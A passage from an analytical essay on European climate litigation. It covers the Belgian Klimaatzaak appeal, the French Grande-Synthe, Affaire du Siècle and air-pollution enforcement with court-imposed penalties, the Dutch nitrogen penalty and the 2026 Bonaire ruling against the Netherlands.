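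He also sees an advantage in the order. Belgium's constitution protects each government's autonomy much better than it encourages cooperation, and the order gives three of the governments a legal reason to reach an agreement. That is plausible, but the pressure is uneven. A government that expects the others to take most of the blame has less reason to compromise, and the order includes no fallback division of the cuts in case the talks fail. The court could have avoided this by giving each government its own percentage, but it would then have had to choose between Flemish industry and Brussels commuters itself.

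### What critics and defenders say

Zuhal Demir, then the Flemish environment minister, called the ruling judicial activism and thought it especially problematic that French-speaking judges had issued it. The Flemish government's lawyers argued more carefully.

Omega Law's *VLAAMS GEWEST / KLIMAATZAAK* (2023) is a letter of advice on the Flemish Region's possible appeal to the Court of Cassation. The lawyers saw no reasonable prospect of winning by arguing that Klimaatzaak had no right to sue or that the civil courts had no jurisdiction. They recommended challenging the minimum emissions cut of 55 per cent, on the grounds that no statute or treaty requires it of Belgium and no citizen has a right to a particular level of emissions. In their view, the judges had therefore written a general rule of their own, which Belgian law forbids, and had ignored the other rights and interests that a government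 must protect.

Schoukens, a professor of environmental law at Ghent, replies that a duty of care can go further than written rules in any liability case, and asks why this should apply to private individuals but not to the state. He also thinks the judges' refusal to order a 61 per cent cut shows that they took the separation of powers seriously. His first point is a good defence of the finding that the governments were at fault, but it supports the order less well, because Omega Law's lawyers argue that a court may impose preventive measures only where an existing legal rule already prescribes specific conduct. They conceded that this argument might fail, since the emissions cuts are also meant to reduce harm people are suffering now.

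Other objections come from EU law. Power stations and heavy industry in the EU must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, and the EU limits the total number of permits. Sottiaux, Roes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyse van Unierechtelijke argumenten tegen het klimaatarrest*, a memorandum for the Flemish minister, that if Flanders forces a refinery to cut its emissions, the refinery needs fewer permits and a plant in another country can use them. Flemish emissions fall while European emissions stay about the same. In the Netherlands, closing a coal plant similarly moved some emissions abroad.

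The argument does not apply to transport, buildings or farming, which had no such permit market when the court ruled. For these sectors, the EU sets a minimum contribution for each country and expressly allows stricter national targets. Sottiaux and colleagues themselves find it hard to argue convincingly that EU law forbids Belgium from going further in them.

The EU's target for Belgium in these sectors is 47 per cent, measured from 2005 and excluding the industries in the permit system. The court's 55 per cent is measured from 1990 and covers all of Belgium's emissions. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, though commentators often set them side by side to show that the judges asked for more than the EU does.

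Sottiaux and colleagues also argue that the judges indirectly declared the EU's targets incompatible with human rights, which only the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg may do. Flanders had asked the judges to refer the question to that court, but they refused. They reasoned that the EU sets minimum requirements, so a country that does only the minimum can breach the European Convention even if nothing is wrong with the EU's rules.

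Slautsky defends the ruling overall but takes the democratic objection more seriously than the technical ones. Like the South Korean judges, he thinks courts have good reason to intervene on climate because elected politicians neglect people who cannot vote for them, and he counts people abroad among these. But the hostile reaction in Flanders made him doubt that the political consensus the Belgian judges relied on existed. The EU, the federal coalition and Wallonia had endorsed a 55 per cent cut in some form, but the Flemish government had not accepted it as binding on Flanders, and the order cannot work well without Flemish cooperation.

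### The postponed penalty

Klimaatzaak had asked for a penalty payment of one million euros for each month of delay in reaching the 2030 target, starting on 1 August 2031. It also asked for 10,000 euros for each day the governments were late with their emissions report for 2030.

The larger penalty would come to 12 million euros a year, or about one euro for each person in Belgium. Rebuilding an energy system costs far more, so the penalty's effect would probably depend more on the embarrassment of paying it than on the amount.

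The appeal judges saw no legal obstacle to a penalty but did not think one was necessary yet. They would not assume that the governments would disobey. They postponed the decision until they had the official emissions figures for 2022 to 2024 and Belgium's updated national energy and climate plan, which was to clarify what each government would contribute. Once these are available, any party can bring the case back to the same court.

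The Belgian judges gave themselves a chance to step in halfway. This corrects a weakness of the Dutch order, under which nobody could go back to court before the deadline. Leaving the penalty undecided also made it harder to challenge. Omega Law advised that Flanders could not appeal against a decision the court had not yet taken.

The judgment came at the end of November 2023, so two of the three years the judges wanted to examine at the checkpoint were over or almost over. Only the 2024 figures could reflect anything the governments did in response, and new climate measures rarely show results within a year. The court also set no interim target. If emissions in 2024 were 30 per cent below the 1990 level, for example, the claimants could say Belgium was far behind, and the governments could reply that they planned to move faster later.

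The supervision is also fairly passive. The judges did not set a hearing date or require regular progress reports, so a party has to reopen the case. Omega Law suggested that Flanders could try to prevent this by arguing that the judges had finished with the case and could no longer add a penalty. The appeal court had already ordered the three governments to pay the legal costs, which Belgian courts normally do only in a final judgment. The lawyers were not sure this argument would succeed. A court that wants to keep a penalty in reserve could avoid it by postponing the decision on costs as well.

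In France, judges have gone beyond the threat of a penalty and made the state pay.

### Where the case stands

The Flemish government appealed to the Court of Cassation in April 2024. The federal government did not join the appeal, although Alexander De Croo, the prime minister at the time, had said that such cases make no difference in practice. The order remains enforceable during the appeal. The Court of Cassation reviews only points of law, so it will not reconsider whether Flemish policy was too weak. It could still overturn the ruling if it decides that judges had no power to set the minimum reduction.

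One of the Flemish arguments has since become weaker. Omega Law had proposed to argue that the European Convention protects particular people in danger and imposes no duty to have a general climate policy. Four months later, in a judgment that cites the Brussels ruling, the Strasbourg court found against Switzerland and confirmed that Article 8 requires states to protect people from climate change.

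No decision by the Court of Cassation or ruling on penalties was known by early December 2026. Countries normally publish their emissions for a given year in the spring two years later, so the last of the figures the appeal judges were waiting for should have been available for several months.

In September 2026 Klimaatzaak started a new campaign, saying that the governments are not carrying out the judgment. Its *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie* says the organisation no longer needs to be proved right and now demands compliance. Klimaatzaak opened the campaign in the Brussels parliament on 21 September, also took it to the Flemish parliament, and asked supporters to send their representatives questions for ministers. The assessment that the governments are not complying is the claimants' own, and they give no emissions figures to support it. But the ruling seems to have produced little visible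 change in policy after almost three years, and the governments have only four years left to comply.

The Klimaatzaak appeal ruling has had some effect in court. In October 2025 the Brussels Court of First Instance, which in 2021 had refused to order anything, found the Brussels Region liable for failing to take climate change into account in its planning rules. Schoukens (2026), in *National Report on Recent Developments in Environmental Law*, reports that the judges built partly on the appeal ruling. They banned development on vacant plots larger than half a hectare until the region revises its 2001 land-use plan or until the end of 2026, whichever comes first. Critics said this decision, too, breached the separation of powers, because the judges chose the measure themselves. But the ban applies to a single government and took effect without any agreement between the regions, and anyone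 can see whether builders are obeying it.

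## France since 2020: orders to act, checked and fined by the court

French administrative courts have ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions and to clean up the air in cities. The orders are much the same each time, requiring the government to take "all useful measures" to reach a target already in law, by a date the judges set. After that date the judges check what it has done and can set another deadline or make it pay a penalty. The state has had to pay 40 million euros in penalties over air pollution, but none over climate change.

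The French judges took their emissions target from existing law, whereas the Dutch and Belgian courts had to derive one before they could order it. Most of the argument in France has been about whether the government was on course to meet the target.

### Grande-Synthe: four decisions in five years

In November 2018 Grande-Synthe, a town near Dunkirk, asked the president, the prime minister and the environment minister to take all useful measures to reduce France's emissions. They did not answer. After more than two months, their silence counted as a refusal, which an administrative court can quash like any other decision. A French claimant can therefore ask the government to act and challenge its silence even if there is no plan to quash, whereas the judges in Ireland needed a plan they could cancel.

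The case went to the Conseil d'État (Council of State), France's highest administrative court. In November 2020 the court dismissed the town's demand for new legislative initiatives, as it recalled in its next decision (Conseil d'État, 2021). According to *La décision « Commune de Grande Synthe »*, a commentary from the Paris research institute IDDRI, the judges saw a gap between France's policies and its targets, and asked the state for more information before ruling on the rest of the case.

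| Decision | What the court required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2020 | Evidence that France could still reach its 2030 target | Three months |
| 1 July 2021 | All useful measures to reach the target | 31 March 2022 |
| 10 May 2023 | Further measures, and proof of their effect | 30 June 2024, with a first report by 31 December 2023 |
| 24 October 2025 | Nothing more | Case closed |

The main target, which parliament had put in the Energy Code, was to cut emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. An EU regulation added a cut of 37 per cent from 2005 levels in the sectors outside the EU's permit market. Like Ireland and Britain, France also has carbon budgets, with an indicative ceiling for each year. A later commentary by IDDRI notes that these ceilings are easy to compare with actual emissions. The court could therefore check progress long before 2030.

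In May 2023 the judges decided that the government had not yet done enough and, according to the press release *Emissions de gaz à effet de serre (2023)*, had to take new measures and report on them by the end of the year. A court official responsible for enforcing judgments wrote to the ministry in December 2023. A year later the official's section sent the judges a memorandum on what the state had done, and the claimants could respond to it. In July 2025 the judges held a hearing with both sides and the High Council on Climate, an independent expert body.

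In its final decision, *Municipality of Grande-Synthe and others* (2025), the Conseil d'État required evidence that France would reach the 2030 targets "with a sufficient safety margin". Meeting the yearly ceilings was not enough, because a pandemic or another outside event might have lowered emissions. The judges also looked at new policies, including any that would raise emissions, and at expert forecasts of their effects.

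These are the figures they had, in millions of tonnes:

| Year | Indicative ceiling | Emissions | Below the ceiling by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 445 | 436 | 9 |
| 2020 | 439 | 396 | 43 |
| 2021 | 426 | 420 | 6 |
| 2022 | 413 | 403 | 10 |
| 2023 | 400 | 376 | 24 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 384 | 369 | 15 |
| 2025 (forecast) | 370 | 366 | 4 |

Official projections, which counted only measures adopted by the end of 2023, showed emissions falling by 39.5 per cent by 2030. The judges expected newer measures to reduce them further. They concluded that the targets were "reasonably attainable", declared both earlier orders fully carried out and closed the case. They did not impose the penalty the claimants had requested, which was 75 million euros for each further half-year of delay, to be shared among five public bodies. The claimants received 6,000 euros towards their legal costs.

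The conclusion is defensible, but the safety margin is hard to find. The projection was half a point short of the target, and in two years emissions had gone from 24 million tonnes below the yearly ceiling to only 4 million below it. Notre Affaire à Tous, one of the claimant organisations, pointed out that emissions had fallen by 1.8 per cent in 2024 and would fall by only 0.8 per cent in 2025. France needs to cut emissions by about 2.5 per cent a year from the 2025 level to reach even the old target. If emissions fell by 0.8 per cent again in 2026, they would be about 5 million tonnes above that year's ceiling of 358 million tonnes.

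The target was also out of date. The EU had raised France's 37 per cent target to 47.5 per cent in 2023, and the government had drafted, but not adopted, a national strategy that aimed for 50 per cent below 1990 levels. An energy and climate law due by July 2023 had not been passed either. The judges held that these changes were irrelevant because they were enforcing an order from July 2021 and had to use the targets of that date. An enforcement judge who applied the new targets would in effect be deciding a new case. But checking compliance took more than four years, and by then the law required much more of the state than the order did.

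In December 2025, Notre Affaire à Tous (2025) filed a new petition, again challenging a refusal to take all useful measures. No ruling on it was known by early December 2026.

### The Affaire du Siècle: making good 15 million tonnes

Notre Affaire à Tous, Oxfam France, Greenpeace France and the Fondation pour la Nature et l'Homme had also sued the state in the Paris administrative court in March 2019, in a case they called the Affaire du Siècle ("case of the century"). It led to an order about past emissions, whereas Grande-Synthe was about whether France would reach a future target.

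In February the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2021) held the state responsible for ecological damage, a French legal term for harm to nature itself, because France had exceeded its carbon budget for 2015 to 2018. It awarded each claimant organisation one euro. In October the court ordered the government to repair the damage by 31 December 2022, which meant keeping emissions far enough below later carbon budgets to offset the excess.

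The Connexion reported that the excess was 62 million tonnes. Most of it had been offset by the time of the order. Emissions were about 7 million tonnes below the ceiling in 2019 and, as the law firm Soulier Avocats notes, about 40 million below it in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. This left 15 million tonnes of the excess to be offset.

| | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Excess over the 2015 to 2018 budget | 62 |
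| Saved in 2019 and 2020 | 47 |
| Left to make good by the end of 2022 | 15 |
| Saved in 2021 and 2022 | 10 or 12 |
| Left at the end of 2022 | 5 or 3 |

The last two rows come from the December 2023 judgment in which the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2023) checked whether the state had complied. The amount depended on whether the judges used the ministry's revised ceilings or those of the High Council on Climate, but the state had missed the deadline under both.

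Three of the organisations asked for a penalty of 1.1025 billion euros. They based this on the official value that the French state assigns to a tonne of carbon dioxide when it assesses policies, which was 54 euros in 2018 and rises by about 8.17 euros every half-year. At that rate, each half-year of delay added roughly 122.5 million euros to the cost of making good the excess of 15 million tonnes. They multiplied this amount by the nine half-years they counted since the end of 2018.

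The court refused because the state seemed to have caught up. Emissions in the first quarter of 2023 were 5 million tonnes lower than a year before, which the judges thought enough to cover the remaining excess, and nobody had argued that the trend was about to reverse. The claimants objected that Covid-19, mild winters and the war in Ukraine had caused much of the fall. The judges replied that they only had to decide whether the state had made up for the past excess, not why emissions had fallen. They added that the lockdowns were themselves government decisions.

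The claimants had a stronger objection about forests and soils, which had absorbed 83 to 92 million tonnes less carbon dioxide than expected, a shortfall larger than the original excess. But the 2021 judgment had left forests and land use out of its calculation of the damage, and the judges said they could not change that basis at the enforcement stage. As in the Netherlands, the choice of what to count mattered more than most of the government's measures.

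By the inventory and ceilings that the Conseil d'État used in 2025, France's emissions for 2021 and 2022 combined were 16 million tonnes below its ceilings, so it would have met the deadline. A billion-euro penalty for missing it by 3 or 5 million tonnes would have looked mistaken two years later.

The organisations challenged the refusal. In December the Conseil d'État (2024) ruled that they had come to the wrong court and passed the case to the Paris administrative court of appeal. No decision from that court was known by early December 2026.

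### Forty million euros for dirty air

A 2008 EU directive limits air pollutants. For nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from diesel engines, the limit is a yearly average of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Many French cities exceeded it. The campaign group Les Amis de la Terre France asked the government to act, and the government refused. In July 2017 the Conseil d'État quashed the refusal and ordered air quality plans by 31 March 2018. The plans had to bring pollution below the limits "in the shortest time possible".

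Three years later the judges found that the government had not done enough. They gave it six more months, after which it would owe 10 million euros for every half-year of delay. In the decision that ended the case, the Conseil d'État (2025) describes what happened next.

| Decision | Zones where the nitrogen dioxide order was still unfulfilled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 12 | None |
| July 2020 | 7 | Threat of €10 million per half-year |
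| August 2021 | 5 | €10 million for one half-year |
| October 2022 | 4 | €20 million for two |
| November 2023 | 2 | €10 million for two |
| April 2025 | 0 | None |

In November 2023, the Conseil d'État halved the fine to 5 million euros per half-year because the air had improved. Only Paris and Lyon still exceeded the air pollution limits.

French law normally allows a court to send part of a penalty to the state budget, so that the claimant does not get a windfall. That would be pointless when the state is the one paying. The judges therefore gave most of the money to bodies that work on the problem and are sufficiently independent of the government. Over the three payments it went as follows:

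| Recipient | Total |
|---|---|
| ADEME, the environment and energy agency | €12.55 million |
| CEREMA, a public centre for transport and planning expertise | €10 million |
| ANSES, the food, environmental and occupational health agency | €8 million |
| INERIS, the institute for industrial risks | €4 million |
| Four regional air-monitoring associations | €5.29 million |
| Les Amis de la Terre France | €0.16 million |

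The case ended on 25 April 2025, when the judges declared the 2017 order fully carried out. The claimants had wanted another 20 million euros for the year to July 2024 and a doubling of the rate. Paris was still slightly over the limit, with 41 to 44 micrograms expected for 2024 at its three worst stations. But the worst reading had been 73 in 2019, and new forecasts showed the whole city complying in 2026 instead of 2030. The judges found the measures now in place precise and credible enough.

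Those measures included low-emission zones, which keep older vehicles out of Paris and Lyon. Six months later, in the last Grande-Synthe decision, the same court noted that parliament was considering abolishing such zones. If parliament does so, the judges in the air-pollution case can no longer respond, and someone will have to bring a new case.

### Ten million euros for Dutch nitrogen

A Dutch court has also attached a penalty to an environmental order against the state. Nitrogen compounds from manure and traffic settle on heaths and bogs and damage plants that need poor soil. Dutch law requires the state to cut nitrogen deposition below a critical level on half the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature by the end of 2030. In January, The Hague District Court (2025) ordered the state to meet that target and to put the most vulnerable areas first. If the state fails, it must pay the claimant,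 Greenpeace Nederland, a single sum of 10 million euros.

As in France, the number came from a statute. Greenpeace had also asked for a higher target of 74 per cent. Van der Veen (2025), in *Privaatrechtelijke aspecten*, explains that the judges refused it because it came from a policy document, and courts may not change what an act of parliament says. They also refused to enforce the statutory target for 2025 because the state had fallen too far behind to reach it.

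Dutch judges had never before imposed a penalty on the state in a public-interest case of this kind, according to *De dwangsom in het algemeen belang?* (Hanrath, Nilwik and Stolk, 2025). Judges normally trust the government to obey, but this time they saw special reasons not to, including that the state had done little about its own targets and had scrapped important nitrogen measures.

The agriculture ministry announced an appeal in a letter to parliament of 11 April, *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS (2025)*. The order remains enforceable during the appeal. According to Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026), both sides have since exchanged written arguments, and Greenpeace has raised its own objections to the judgment. No appeal ruling was known by early December 2026.

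### Do fines move a state that pays them from its own budget?

A penalty payment is meant to make obeying cheaper than disobeying. This works on a company choosing between a 50,000-euro repair and a 100,000-euro penalty, but much less well on a state. The Dutch government planned to spend 457 billion euros in 2025, so a 10-million-euro penalty equals about twelve minutes of its spending, and cutting nitrogen pollution costs far more than that. Hanrath and colleagues report that Urgenda's director once estimated that a climate case would need a penalty of between 100 million and 2 billion euros.

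Hanrath and colleagues argue that a very large penalty would leave less money for schools or hospitals and would take spending decisions away from parliament. Penalties can also be hard to collect, because the law protects many state assets from seizure. In Belgium, which has a similar rule, bailiffs enforcing penalties over asylum reception took a freezer and a coffee machine from a ministry, and their sale raised 115 euros.

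About 86 per cent of the 40 million euros in French payments went to public agencies, and a government that funds an agency can reduce its grant by whatever the court awards it. There is no evidence that France did this, but the possibility weakens the penalty. In their common rules on penalties, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg legislators gave the money to the claimant because a penalty that the state paid to itself would have little effect. Under those rules, however, taxpayers may end up funding a campaign group, which is politically awkward.

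There is also a case for penalties. Hanrath and colleagues note that it has become harder to justify trusting the state to obey. In a dispute about aircraft noise at Schiphol airport, the Dutch state said in advance that it would not obey an order for stricter limits if a court issued one. They also think a penalty need not match the cost of complying. Judges can start with a low penalty, as a public signal that the government is disobeying a court, and raise it later.

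The air-pollution case is the best available test of whether penalties speed up compliance, and its results are mixed. Pollution fell while the state was paying, and in Paris it fell faster than official forecasts had predicted. But the number of zones still failing the nitrogen dioxide order fell by about 1.7 a year in the three years before the penalty (from 12 to 7) and by about 1.5 a year in the nearly five years after it (from 7 to 0). These rates give no sign that the penalty sped up compliance, though the comparison is rough because officials had redrawn some of the zones and the last ones were big cities with the most traffic.

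The court fined the national government, which could pressure the cities but did not run their roads. Local authorities took some of the measures that worked. Greater Lyon extended its low-emission zone to the ring roads, where the area's last monitoring station still over the pollution limit stood. Paris cut the speed limit on its ring road from 70 to 50 kilometres an hour in October 2024, and average pollution at one of the last stations over the limit fell by 5.9 micrograms compared with the previous winter.

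The Conseil d'État fined the state over air pollution but refused to do so over climate, and in both cases it eventually found that the government had taken enough measures. Both times, ministers had to submit figures repeatedly, and the judges could reject them. This repeated checking probably did more than the fines, although fewer diesel cars, Covid-19 and high energy prices also helped. Hanrath and colleagues likewise suggest court monitoring, or requiring the state to produce a compliance plan, as alternatives to a large penalty.

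If a court wants to impose a penalty, a recurring one has the advantage that the court must decide again at each payment date whether the state has complied. The Dutch nitrogen penalty falls due only once, after the end of 2030. Once the state has paid, it can keep missing the target without paying more unless Greenpeace persuades a court to impose another penalty.

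## The Netherlands, 2026: an order to set and justify new targets

On 28 January 2026 The Hague District Court ruled that Dutch climate policy breached the human rights of the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. In *Urgenda*, the same court had ordered a 25 per cent cut in emissions, but this time it left the state to work out the figures. It gave the state 18 months to write into national law binding emissions targets that comply with UN climate agreements, and to disclose how much the country can still emit.

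### Strasbourg's list of what a climate policy must contain

When the Dutch Supreme Court decided *Urgenda* in 2019, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on a national climate policy. It did so on 9 April 2024 in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the case of the older Swiss women. It held that under Article 8 national authorities need to:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify what the country will emit until then, with a carbon budget or an equivalent method
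- set interim targets and pathways that could in principle reach the national goal on time
- provide evidence that they have met their targets or are on course to meet them
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence
- act in good time and consistently when they make and carry out the necessary laws

Judges consider the list as a whole, so one gap is not necessarily a breach. Governments must also help people adapt to the warming already happening, publish the relevant information and let those affected take part in decisions.

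Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions and had no rules in force for 2025 to 2030. Its own law had required a 20 per cent cut by 2020, but emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11 per cent below their 1990 level. Despite these failures, the Strasbourg judges ordered no particular measures, because they thought Switzerland was better placed to choose them under the Committee of Ministers' supervision. In effect, the association won a declaration and its legal costs.

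The list is better for checking whether a policy is complete than whether it is strict enough. The legal scholars Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt point out in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) that it offers little help in judging a specific target. The Strasbourg court gave states less freedom over their goals than over their means, but it referred back to each state's duties under national and international law for how ambitious those goals must be.

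The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, addressed those international duties in an advisory opinion in July 2025. Such opinions are not binding, but national judges can use them to interpret binding treaties. Prakken d'Oliveira (2026), a law firm that represented the claimants in the Bonaire case, says the opinion requires states to limit warming to 1.5°C and to make their climate plans as ambitious as possible, given their wealth and past emissions. Some of these duties are to act with appropriate care, and others are to achieve a particular result. According to Freshfields' *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), the Hague judges were among the first to rely on the opinion, which they treated as authoritative guidance.

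### Greenpeace's demands and the court's answers

Bonaire has about 26,000 inhabitants, many of them poor, and its southern end is barely above sea level. The Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, an English summary of the judgment, gives a projected sea level rise of 14 to 37 centimetres by 2050 and 31 to 127 centimetres by 2100. The rise will depend largely on global emissions.

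Greenpeace Nederland and eight islanders sued the state on 11 January 2024. According to Climate Case Chart, the court ruled that September that Greenpeace could proceed but the islanders could not, because the organisation's claim already covered their interests. The Irish and German courts had instead allowed only individuals to bring human rights claims.

| Greenpeace's demand | The court's decision |
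|---|---|
| Net zero by 2030, after deducting cuts that the Netherlands pays for abroad | Dismissed |
| Net zero on Dutch territory by 2040 | Dismissed |
| A national carbon budget, with an explanation of why it is a fair share | No budget required, but the state must disclose the emission allowance behind its policy |
| An adaptation plan by 2027 | An adaptation plan that covers Bonaire, drawn up and carried out by 2030 |

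The judges also rejected the claim under Article 2, the right to life. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands’ climate policy breaches human rights* explains that Greenpeace had not shown an acute threat to the lives of the islanders as a group, because the danger varies with where people live, their health and their income. The court did declare that the state had breached Article 8 and discriminated against the islanders. Neither Clifford Chance nor the court's summary lists a penalty payment among the orders.

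The adaptation order was easier to justify. The state had known for three decades that Bonaire was especially vulnerable, but took no concrete steps towards a climate policy for the island until after a recommendation in 2023. It had acted earlier and more systematically for the European Netherlands. The judges accepted that a tropical island and a river delta need different protection, but the differences made action on Bonaire more urgent, and the state could not explain why it had acted later there. The court took its 2030 deadline from a UN framework in which governments had agreed to have adaptation plans in place and under way by then.

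### Finding a target inadequate without knowing the right one

The Dutch Climate Act requires net zero emissions by 2050. For 2030, ministers need only "strive" for a cut of 55 per cent from 1990 levels, which Greenpeace thought was far below the country's fair share. The judges asked the state to justify its figure, and it could not. Unlike the Belgian court, they did not calculate the country's fair share themselves, which they would have had to do to agree with Greenpeace in full.

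The judges thought there were strong signs that the Dutch target was below the UN's minimum for developed countries. On the state's arguments, they wrote, "it cannot be established that this is not the case". This wording puts the burden on the state to show that its target meets the minimum. The state had also not explained why it was fair for Dutch emissions per person to stay well above the average that the global carbon budget allows, or why it based its targets on past emissions, a method called grandfathering that favours heavy polluters.

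The other faults were clear from the documents. The 2030 target was not binding, and official forecasters put the chance of reaching it below 5 per cent. The Netherlands had no interim targets between 2030 and 2050. Nobody had set out how much the country would emit on the way to net zero, or how that amount related to the 1.5°C goal.

An inspector can reject a dam's safety file in the same way. Suppose the owner keeps the water at 40 metres but cannot produce a calculation showing that the wall will hold, or explain why similar dams keep their water lower. The inspector can conclude that the owner has not shown 40 metres to be safe without knowing whether the safe level is 38 metres or 30.

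This kept the court out of the argument over how large a cut the defendant must make, which usually causes climate claimants the most trouble. De Jong and van Asselt compare the case against the oil company Shell, in which the group Milieudefensie sought a 45 per cent cut in the company's emissions by 2030. On appeal, uncertainty about which percentage applied to a single company was a crucial reason why the claim over emissions from the use of Shell's products failed. Similar uncertainty played no substantial part in the Bonaire case. However, a state that loses because it did not justify its target can keep the same target and win a later case by justifying it better.

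### The 43 per cent in the background

The court did use a numerical benchmark from the 2022 UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, where governments recognised that global emissions had to fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. It treated this figure as a binding standard for developed countries, although the South Korean Constitutional Court had declined to derive any national duty from it. De Jong and van Asselt think the Hague court gave conference decisions the same rank as treaty provisions without a clear legal basis, and without engaging with the International Court of Justice's reasoning on when such decisions are binding.

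Lawyers disagree about whether the judgment sets a minimum emissions cut. De Jong and van Asselt read it as finding the existing targets insufficient without determining what would suffice. The climate ministry's lawyers, in a note written on the day of the ruling (*Uitspraak Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire*, 2026), read it as requiring a cut of at least 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030.

If 43 per cent is the minimum, the Netherlands seems to meet it on paper. Clifford Chance did the arithmetic:

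| | Starting level (Mt) | Cut by 2030 | Emissions left in 2030 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch target, from 1990 | 226.6 | 55% | 102 |
| UN benchmark, from 2019 | 180.7 | 43% | 103 |

The judges said that the two percentages are hard to compare because the Dutch figures leave out much of the emissions from aviation and shipping, which are large in a country with Schiphol airport and the port of Rotterdam. That is a fair reason to ask the state for an explanation, but it does not show that the target is too low. The case against the Dutch target is stronger if a rich country must do more than the global average, and on that point the court could rely on the state's silence about emissions per person.

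The findings that came from Strasbourg's list are much harder to dispute. Whatever the right percentage may be, the text of the Climate Act contains no binding target for 2030 and no target at all between 2030 and 2050.

### How much the court told the legislature to do

The judges followed the Supreme Court's distinction in *Urgenda* between setting a goal and dictating the content of a law. They also noted that courts should show restraint when an order leads to rules that affect people outside the case. For those reasons they did not set the figures themselves and refused to prescribe particular climate measures.

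The order nevertheless comes closer to an instruction to legislate than the one in *Urgenda*. The state could in theory have complied with the 2015 order by closing plants and paying subsidies, without any new rules, whereas the new order requires rules that set targets. Those targets must be absolute, cover the whole economy, include interim steps up to 2050 and comply with named UN agreements. Clifford Chance thinks that this level of detail leaves the state limited flexibility and raises the question of what counts as an order to legislate. The Dutch wording, *nationale regelgeving*, is broad enough to include rules that ministers issue themselves, which may help to defend the order. The government has chosen to amend the Climate Act.

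Unlike the German and South Korean constitutional courts, the Hague court did not rule on the validity of its country's climate statute. The Dutch Climate Act stays in force even if the state misses the deadline, so the islanders do not risk losing the targets they already have.

### What happens if the new targets are too weak

The court made its orders enforceable immediately, even during an appeal. The ministry's lawyers told their minister that the court did this because the orders only required the state to honour obligations it had already accepted. The deadline for the new targets is 28 July 2027.

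If the state adopts nothing by then, it has clearly breached the order. If it adopts weak targets, Greenpeace can start what Dutch lawyers call an execution dispute, in which a judge decides whether the state has carried out the judgment. That judge can review the choices behind the new targets. Suppose the new law sets a cut of 57 per cent for 2030 and 75 per cent for 2040, and in the explanatory notes the state again starts from past emissions without saying why that is fair. The judge could hold that the state has repeated the fault the court found in 2026 and has still not complied.

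The judge could not order an 80 per cent target, because an execution judge enforces the judgment as it stands and the court had dismissed Greenpeace's claim for specific reductions. The French Conseil d'État faced a similar limit when it had to enforce the targets of 2021 after the law had changed. A court could still order a specific reduction on appeal, if Greenpeace contests the dismissal, or in a new suit. Even a state with satisfactory targets may face another case over whether it is meeting them.

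De Jong and van Asselt call this a dialogue between court and state. They welcome the idea but doubt that the order is clear enough to make it work. Anyone can check whether new rules exist after 18 months, but whether the targets are a fair share depends on moral and political choices and on the method chosen. De Jong and van Asselt are not sure that the judgment gives either the state or an execution judge enough guidance on this. They also ask what happens if the judge rejects the new targets, because at some point a court may have to say what would be adequate. The order's main weakness seems to be that it postpones the question of the right number, perhaps for years, and leaves it unanswered if the state keeps returning with slightly better reasons.

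### Targets first, allowance afterwards

The first misunderstanding arose within months, over whether the state had to disclose its remaining emission allowance at once, after six months, or together with the targets. On 28 July 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (Quell, 2026) reported that the broadcaster NOS had found the government was failing to carry out the ruling. Members of parliament then asked the climate minister why she had let the date for disclosing the allowance pass. In her reply of 3 September, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) denied that she had missed the date. A correction judgment of 18 March had confirmed that the state also had 18 months to disclose the allowance.

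According to her answers, the government will first set the reduction targets, based on IPCC reports, and then calculate the allowance from them. It sees no need to ask the country's Scientific Climate Council or its environmental assessment agency for a calculation, and it will publish the figure together with the change in the law.

The disclosure could be worthless if the government sets the targets first and then calculates the total emissions allowance from them. Suppose the law allows 100 million tonnes in 2030 and a straight-line decline to zero in 2050. The allowance for those twenty years is then 1,000 million tonnes. With a slower decline, it might be 1,300 million. Any set of targets produces a matching allowance, so an allowance calculated this way cannot show that the targets are fair.

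The finance ministry had earlier done the calculation in the opposite direction, and the judges referred to its work. According to Van Veldhoven-van der Meer and Karremans (2026), the ministry started with the global budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C and gave the Netherlands a share in proportion to its population, ignoring past emissions. A rough version can start from the IPCC's budget for an even chance, which was 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Dutch are about 0.22 per cent of the world's people, so their share is 1.1 billion tonnes. They have been emitting well over 100 million tonnes a year, which would use up that share by about 2030.

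The court did not impose equal shares per person, and a government could have good reasons to reject them. But a reader can judge those reasons only if the government compares its planned emissions with an independent measure of a fair share. In July the two ministers wrote that they would consider whether the finance ministry's assumptions offered the most robust method. The September answers suggest otherwise. If the government publishes only the sum of its own targets, an execution judge will have to decide whether that counts as disclosing the allowance on which policy is based.

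### Moves to keep campaign groups out of court

The judges had reasons to be cautious. De Jong and van Asselt describe a strong feeling among politicians, mainly on the right, that civil courts exceed their powers when they issue orders with large effects on society. They also report initiatives in parliament to restrict interest groups' ability to sue the state. Two weeks after the Bonaire ruling, a member of parliament for the farmers' party BBB sent the government written questions about the independence of the Hague court (Vermeer and Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

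Such restrictions might achieve less than their supporters hope. The court turned away the eight islanders because Greenpeace was already representing them, and that reason would no longer apply if the law barred Greenpeace from suing. The Strasbourg judgment is another obstacle, because the court there accepted the Swiss women's association as a claimant and held that the Swiss courts had breached its right of access to a court by refusing to examine its case properly. Still, eight islanders without an organisation behind them would struggle to pay for a case like this one.

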